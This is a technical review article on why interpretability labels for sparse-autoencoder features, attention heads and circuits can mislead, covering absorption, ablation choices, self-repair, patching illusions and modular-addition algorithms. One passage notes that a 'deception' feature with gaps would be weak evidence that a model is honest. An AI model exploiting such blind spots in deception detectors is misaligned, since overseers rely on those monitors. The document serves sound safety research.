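Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to label than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated the features in Pythia-70M as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. Neurons may also be the wrong unit to explain in image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier, explanations based on the main directions of variation were more complete and easier to understand than those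 based on neurons.

Scoring has also improved. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that take much less compute than predicting every activation. In "detection", a language model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

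In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked what a high score on these tests means by applying them to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models.

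As a control, the researchers used a trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance. This suggests that a random network can score well simply because it still represents the same token the same way every time. Most of the random network's features respond to one token or a few, which is consistent with this explanation. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the scores didn't reflect this difference.

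Labels such as "the word 'table'" may accurately predict when a feature of a random network is active, even though the feature has no learned function to describe. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the labels capture anything the model learned, unless the same procedure scores much lower on a random network. Heap and colleagues claim only that these averages can't show that the features of trained models are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless.

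### "Starts with S", except for "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that fires on tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Anyone who looked at its examples would label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

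Chanin and colleagues tested this second feature by giving the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and measuring how strongly it preferred the right letter. For "short", ablating the second feature reduced this preference far more than ablating any other. But when they removed the part of the feature's direction that a probe had identified with "starts with S" and ablated the rest, there was no significant effect. The "short" feature had taken over encoding the fact that "short" starts with S, which they call feature absorption.

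Absorption follows from the way sparse autoencoders learn. Training rewards them for rebuilding the model's values accurately and penalises them for the total activation of their features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the model's value for the token is their sum. There are two ways to rebuild it:

- Both features fire with strength 1, for a total of 2.
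- One feature points along the sum of the two directions and fires with strength √2, or about 1.41.

Both rebuild the value exactly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. The second works only because "short" always starts with S, so the two directions always occur together on that word. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the more general one stopped firing whenever the more specific one was present.

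They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the number of features or the strength of the penalty didn't eliminate it. Absorption makes both labels inaccurate. "Starts with S" is too broad for the first feature, and "short" omits part of what the second feature does. The examples that activate either feature most strongly wouldn't reveal the problem.

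Misses of this kind seem to be common beyond spelling. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model writes new passages similar to those that activate a feature. Human judges couldn't tell the new passages from the originals, but many features with clear labels didn't fire reliably on them. Average reliability fell as the number of features in an autoencoder grew. The test includes only features that still fire when the passage is cut short, so it may favour simple features.

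### Is "Einstein" one feature or six?

A label can also describe a feature's activations accurately but give the false impression that the feature is one of the model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the dictionaries, or full sets of features, that different autoencoders learned for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way.

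Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in a dictionary of 768 features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe the unmatched share as about a third. The share depends on the dictionaries compared and the threshold for a match. When two dictionaries were the same size, 94% of their features matched.

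Most of the unmatched features carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, since adding them tended to make it more accurate. For instance, only the larger dictionary had a feature for "make sure". On text where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger one's from 2.23 to 2.52.

Other features in large dictionaries turned out to be combinations. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, and it approximated each as a combination of about four parts on average. The parts of an "Albert Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

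The penalty that causes absorption also encourages these combinations. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, would describe a blue square with two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, would need only one. Both dictionaries would be accurate, and "blue square" would be a correct label for a feature in the second.

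A feature's absence from a smaller dictionary is therefore no evidence against its label, but it is evidence against the idea that there is one correct list of features, each with one correct name. Lin and Liu go further, arguing that if no such list exists, attributing causal effects to individual features is unjustified. That seems too strong, because removing the "blue square" feature could have a real and predictable effect whether or not blue squares are a basic unit in the model.

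### Removing features by their labels

Marks and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that people can use labels to predict an intervention's effect. They trained classifiers on top of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

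The researchers identified the features with the most influence on each classifier, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They judged whether each feature was relevant to a person's profession by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They removed those they judged irrelevant, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the person's profession and their gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

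| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Same features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

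The human judgements almost eliminated the classifiers' reliance on gender, without any training examples of male nurses or female professors. In Pythia, the judgements worked about as well as choosing the 55 features by their measured effect on gender predictions, a method that requires balanced data. The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

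This tests the labels as a group. A judge only needs to know whether a feature has to do with someone's profession, so a label could be wrong in detail and still lead to the right decision. The search for influential features had also done much of the selection before anyone read a label, especially in Gemma, where the judges kept only three features. Removing the same number of features at random from those 67 or 46 would have been a stricter comparison. Even so, the judgements could have been wrong, and in Pythia the classifier became much better at predicting profession after the features judged irrelevant were removed.

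### When a useful feature has the wrong label

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) classify a label's success at predicting activations as evidence of association. Such success shows that the feature and the concept occur together, but not that the feature has any causal role. An intervention like Marks and colleagues' provides evidence of an effect, but Joshi and colleagues argue that even this can't establish exactly what a feature means, since several descriptions may fit the same result.

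A feature can be useful without an exact description or even a label. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Error terms, which stand for whatever the autoencoders fail to capture, contributed to the features' result. The comparison depends on what the features do in the model, so it would not change if all their labels were wrong.

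How much an inaccurate label matters depends on how the feature is used. To remove a bias from a classifier, a feature may only need to have roughly the expected effect, and Marks and colleagues could check the result on balanced data. A feature used as a detector has to fire on every case its label covers. Chanin and colleagues point out that this is a particular concern for features meant to track deception, and AI developers already cite labelled features in their safety reports. If a "deception" feature has a gap like the one at "short", the fact that it doesn't fire is poor evidence that the model is being honest.

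## How can a standard test support a wrong label?

Examples and attention patterns show when a component is active or which tokens it attends to. Ablation and activation patching give stronger evidence because the researcher changes the model's internals and observes the effect on the output. But a component can pass either test without performing the function in its label, or fail despite performing it. The reasons range from coding errors to the way later layers respond to the intervention.

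### Zeroing a slice that belongs to no head

An attention layer in GPT-2 small computes the outputs of its 12 heads separately, joins them into one vector, and multiplies that vector by an output matrix. Each number in the result can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so to ablate one head, a researcher has to zero its slice of the vector before the multiplication.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. Suppose a layer has two heads that output 3 and 1, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head before the matrix is applied gives (1, −1), and removing the second gives (3, 3). Zeroing the first number after the matrix is applied gives (0, 2), which matches neither result.

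The faulty code still produced a score for every head. Huang compared these scores with those from corrected code on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small reads four common words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, where the correlation was 0.001, so anyone labelling heads from the faulty scores would have chosen them almost at random.

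A short test of the code would have caught the error. During an ablation, the chosen head's slice of the matrix's input should be zero and the rest unchanged. The faulty version leaves the whole input as it was.

Even with correct code, a test can support a wrong label. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose ablation did the most damage, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five. Three of the five can't be induction heads in the usual sense, because they are in the first layer and induction heads rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Someone could still give them that label based on the ablation result, since the task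 is a textbook case of induction. Huang makes no claim about what the heads compute.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Researchers who have correctly chosen what to ablate must still decide how to ablate it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including what to substitute for the removed value, whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along certain connections, and whether to do so at every token. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

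Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original test. The score rose substantially when they replaced the signals along connections outside the circuit instead of the outputs of heads outside it. The version of the test that best matches the published hypothesis uses this method and the token positions that the circuit specifies, and it gave a median score well above 100%. Using values from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring the token positions. The score also rose as more sentences went into the averages.

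Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a considerably higher score. The scores for single sentences also vary widely, and a few outliers are in the tens of thousands of percent.

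These differences aren't all noise, because the replacement value partly determines what the test measures. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections supplies only the position of each token. Replacing that signal with its value on another input changes nothing, since the third token is third in every input, so the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, so the connection looks essential.

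An earlier benchmark had used the second answer as the correct circuit when testing three search methods that replace values in the first way, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that matches the kind of ablation the methods use, all three found it perfectly.

The choice of ablation can also determine whether a test supports a label. A head that signals that a name should come next would appear essential under zero ablation, but unimportant under mean ablation over sentences that all end in a name, because the mean would preserve that signal. Both results would be correct, but only the first would support labeling the head as preparing the model to output a name.

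The methods can also rank the same two circuits differently. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by swapping parts of published circuits for parts outside them, which gave them many circuits of equal size. They counted how often the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. They scored the task of completing the dates of a war by whether the second year was later than the first, and the other tasks by how often a circuit matched the full model's answers. On the war task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse in 4.4% of pairs when they used replacement values from other prompts and in 53.4% when they used zeros.

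Zeros are sometimes a better replacement than averages. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, the score favoured the worse circuit 33.9% of the time with averages and 3.9% with zeros. They also compared the circuits that four automatic search methods returned on four tasks. Even with values from other prompts, the score favoured the worse of two circuits in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

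The researchers argue that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs the circuit receives, so a circuit may score highly because it copes well with unusual inputs. In support of this, restoring some of the full model's signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong preferences they had selected. One weakness is that their measure of "better" also replaces outside values with values from other prompts, which should favour the ablation method that does the same over the other two. But this bias can't explain the favoured method's own errors.

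Researchers can check a label by deciding before the test what the circuit or head is supposed to do, choosing the ablation that removes exactly that, and then repeating the test with a different replacement value. If the label holds only under zero ablation, it probably describes the function too specifically.

### Later layers make up for the damage

Self-repair can cause the opposite error by making an important component look unimportant. The backup name movers are the best-known case, but the effect isn't limited to names or to GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts.

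Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top choice. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also impair the later layers that rely on it.

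Two changes in the later layers explain the gap. When one attention layer was ablated, another attention layer slightly further on contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which usually lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which is more evidence against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout produces backup heads.

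The response might have been a reaction to the unusually heavy damage done by removing a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. The repair was seldom complete, and for a single head it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

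Some of this repair doesn't involve any component taking over the head's job. Before scoring the possible next tokens, the model divides its final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a helpful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and nothing else responds, then

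change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor is enough to produce nearly all the repair in Rushing and Nanda's example. They estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair in practice. The effect also depends on the method of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S was larger than S′ in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

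Self-repair can therefore lead to two wrong labels. A researcher may label the ablated head irrelevant, and may label a later head as its backup when that head's contribution grew for some other reason. Comparing the ablated head's direct effect with its total effect would expose the first mistake. To avoid the second, the researcher can ablate the head again while holding the divisor and most of the later components at their original values, which shows where the extra contribution comes from. However, measuring direct effects can't replace ablation, because early layers affect the output almost entirely through later layers and so have almost no direct effect.

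### A patch along an unused direction

If a head or MLP layer carries several kinds of information, patching the whole component changes them all at once. Some researchers therefore patch only one direction in its internal values and leave the rest unchanged. An optimiser can search for a direction whose patch changes the answer in the desired way. If patching that direction makes the model behave as though two names had swapped places, for example, the direction seems to represent the order of the names.

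*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using a network that only copies a number. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

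We can run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on 1 and (5, 0, 5) on 5. The difference along the chosen direction comes entirely from the first unit, but the patch divides it equally between the first two, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output of the run on 5, but through two units that play no part in the network's normal behaviour. Patching either unit alone would have left the output at 1.

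Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected and the second dormant, and argue that MLP layers in real models could contain many such pairs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP compresses 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which name comes first in an IOI sentence, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little to the task. For comparison, they searched the residual stream just after that layer, which should carry this information from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

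The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the values | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, patching a single direction has a large effect, but patching everything helps the model slightly. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output on its own eliminates most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found similar directions for facts, and showed that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening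 along one direction. This would explain why ROME can rewrite facts at layers where causal tracing finds little.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions along which a layer's values vary will usually have some part that later weights ignore, so a disconnected part is a normal feature of the geometry, not a sign of a mistake. They apply the check to the copying network's third unit, which everyone accepts as carrying the input to the output. After they remove its disconnected part, patching from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so a good direction fails the check.

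That figure depends on the vector's length. The removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patched along what remained without restoring its length. With the length restored, the output is 5 for both this direction and the suspect one, because only one direction in this network can affect the output, and removing the disconnected part of either leaves that direction. The check therefore can't be used to distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial there and serves only as an illustration. In GPT-2 small, the check does give different results for the two cases, as the table shows.

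The other dispute is about the size of the effect. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, since their own searches on another model and task reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. Both groups would still reject the label that this MLP normally supplies the information about which name came first, Makelov and colleagues because the patch creates the pathway it appears to find, and Wu and colleagues because the evidence is too weak. Patching the whole component, and then the direction without its disconnected part, would have prevented the label.

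### Heads chosen by where they look

Selecting components by a score can also mislead if the follow-up test would have given the same result for unselected components. Researchers have recently described several kinds of "visual head" in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They find these heads by measuring how much each one attends to the relevant part of an image. To check that the model uses the heads, some researchers steer them, forcing them to attend to a chosen region and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Others mask them, preventing them from attending to the image at all.

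In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) point out that two recent studies each used only one of these checks and compared the heads with a single random set. They applied both checks to 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. The sets came from versions of the score that differed in the question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured. They compared each set with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

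No selected set of attention heads steered the answer significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right region, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. The random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a selection with only one of them could make almost any selection look impressive or useless, depending on which random set was drawn.

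Masking two of the sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points more when the image showed the answer than when it didn't. Masking random sets had almost no such effect, and the two sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random ones. Sets chosen to cause general damage, such as whole layers, reached at most 2.5 points. Both successful sets were chosen by measuring attention at the words of a question that asked the model to find an object. Sets built with the published recipe for "gaze heads", which measures attention at the last token of the prompt, did no better than random ones.

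"Visual head" can mean quite different things depending on how the heads were selected. Changing only which tokens' attention was counted replaced about half of the top 100 heads, whereas the top 100 lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The masking results support the claim that the model needs some of these heads, and the same pattern appeared in several other recent models. But the results don't support the claim that the selected heads are especially effective for steering the answer, which would require them to steer it better than many random sets of heads from the same layers.

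### How steady is a causal effect?

Most of the figures in these tests are averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each IOI sentence, and found that a connection's effect varied widely from one sentence to another. Researchers need faster methods for larger models, and these methods add errors of their own.

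The search for a circuit then amplifies the variation, because it must either include or exclude each connection, even when their effects differ only slightly. Suppose one connection has a true average effect of 0.30 and another 0.29, both effects vary independently between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the circuit has room for only one of them. With 100 sentences, each measured average has a standard error of 0.05, and the weaker connection will come out ahead in about 44% of samples. A different set of sentences from the same templates could therefore produce a different circuit, and a researcher would be explaining the role of a connection that was included by chance.

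Méloux and colleagues tested circuit searches on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. The circuits changed substantially when the researchers resampled the data, reworded the prompts or altered the search settings. Some of these circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well, which is a separate problem from noise.

Some rankings are more stable. In Huang's experiment, the effects of all 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data. But it averaged over 100 nearly identical prompts and ranked whole heads, whereas a circuit search selects from thousands of connections.

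Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrap resampling as a routine control. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and reruns the entire search, perhaps 100 times. A component that appears in 98 of the 100 resulting circuits is a reasonable candidate for a label, unlike one that appears in 55. Resampling only measures the effect of sampling, so a consistent mistake, such as zeroing the wrong slice every time, could easily go undetected.

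### Parts that every task needs

Suppose a researcher ablates an MLP layer and the model can no longer add. She repeats the test on new sums with several kinds of ablation and gets the same result. If the model can't do anything else without the layer either, the layer may still have no particular role in addition.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) looked for this problem in five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions. For each example, the researchers selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most. A task's circuit was the set of components in that top 10% for at least half of its examples. These circuits looked like solid findings. With one search method, a typical example shared 89% of its important components with the task's circuit, and for most tasks, ablating the circuit did much more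 damage than ablating random components of the same kinds.

They then ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. A circuit specific to addition should harm addition more than the other circuits do:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. The circuits overlapped heavily, even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so a label based on any of the six tasks would misdescribe it.

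Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so these components were fairly specific to addition. For the other tasks, ablating the components that distinguished a task's circuit reduced accuracy on different tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons instead of larger parts, the gap rose to 29.4 points with the first method and 26.8 with the second. But the neurons varied so much between examples that a task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. So a neuron's label may be specific to a task and still describe very little of how the model performs it.

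The result also bears on a finding by Merullo and colleagues that 78% of the important heads in GPT-2 medium were the same for the IOI task and for a question about colours. They took this overlap as a sign of a shared method, but Li and Subramani object that the shared heads may simply be ones that every task needs. That is a fair objection to the overlap, but Merullo and colleagues also used the heads' supposed role to predict an intervention that nearly doubled accuracy on the colour task, which would be unlikely if the heads were general-purpose.

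A similar test of Huang's five copying heads used simple addition as the comparison. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right even when intact, so its accuracy on addition couldn't fall. If the test had measured accuracy, any head whose ablation hurt copying would have looked specific to copying. Log-probability can still fall when every answer is wrong. On that measure, ablating the five heads hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than addition, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

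In a larger rerun, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it (p = 0.274). The heads still affected copying, but the rerun did not show that the effect was specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads passed the same test (p = 0.001). Results can therefore differ between closely related models, so anyone who applies a task label to a model needs to run this comparison in that model, preferably with several other tasks it can do.

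## Can two different accounts fit the same network?

Labels in large models are hard to verify, partly because nobody can examine every component. Researchers therefore also train networks on a single arithmetic task, keeping them small enough to analyse almost completely. Careful teams have often disagreed even about these networks.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

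In their account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two inputs using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies.

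Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Take 5 + 4 with 7 in place of 113, so that the right answer is 2:

| Answer c | Score from frequency 1 | Score from frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. Adding a second frequency raises the margin to 1.60, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The real network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

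The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula with those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing other frequencies did not. Hardly any explanation of a language model component has replaced that component in a test without making the model perform worse.

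### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight.

The clock has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's, which ordinary attention can help with. Constant attention can only add the two inputs together. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. They called this the "pizza" algorithm. Its score has an extra factor:

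clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 for both sums under the clock algorithm, but under the pizza algorithm it scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. When the numbers are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 are on a 12-hour dial, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so it can't be used to tell the two sums apart. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair that scores low on one can score higher on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

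For individual circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who tried only the clock formula could easily have taken 75% as fair support for it. Similarly, the first account of the parenthesis checker scored 88% even though it described the wrong quantity.

Two further measurements differed between the networks. The first, "distance irrelevance", is near 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, as it should in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. The second compares how the score responds to small changes in each input. The responses were 99.37% similar with constant attention, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and 33.36% similar with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with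 mixtures of the two kinds of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other.

### Is the clock real?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that these are two algorithms, treating both as versions of one method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, known as a coset, and only 10 is in both sets.

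A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors besides 1, so exact cosets of this kind don't exist. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Combining several frequencies then leaves only one answer. In networks made only of MLP layers, they could replace every neuron with fitted waves at its frequency and keep 100% accuracy on unseen sums.

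Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the values entering the MLP neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In a true clock, those values should trace the edge of a circle, but in both networks they filled the same flat disc, as midpoints do, and two directions explained more than 99% of their variation. Neurons in the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza. The paper concludes that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

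That seems right for the stage they measured, but Zhong and colleagues mainly measured the final scores. Two networks can start from the same disc and then process it differently, for example by correcting more or less fully for short midpoints. A shared starting point doesn't explain the difference between 0.17 and 0.85.

The clock label is therefore best counted as revised. Its first and third steps have held, since the networks do place numbers on circles and produce scores close to the cosine formula. Later work replaced the description of how the network combines the two inputs. An abstract method that covers clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs is easier to confirm than any of the specific accounts because it excludes fewer possibilities, so being more general doesn't automatically make it better.

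A network can also seem to have no simple algorithm because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number appeared to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a frequency analysis suited only to addition. An analysis suited to multiplication finds only a few frequencies and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition. For example, the first six powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. Since 2 and 4 are second and fourth in this list, adding 2 + 4 gives the position of their product. The sixth remainder is 1, which is also the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

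### Representations or cosets?

The clearest dispute between two full explanations is about groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. Modular addition is a simple case, in which the operations are turns of a dial.

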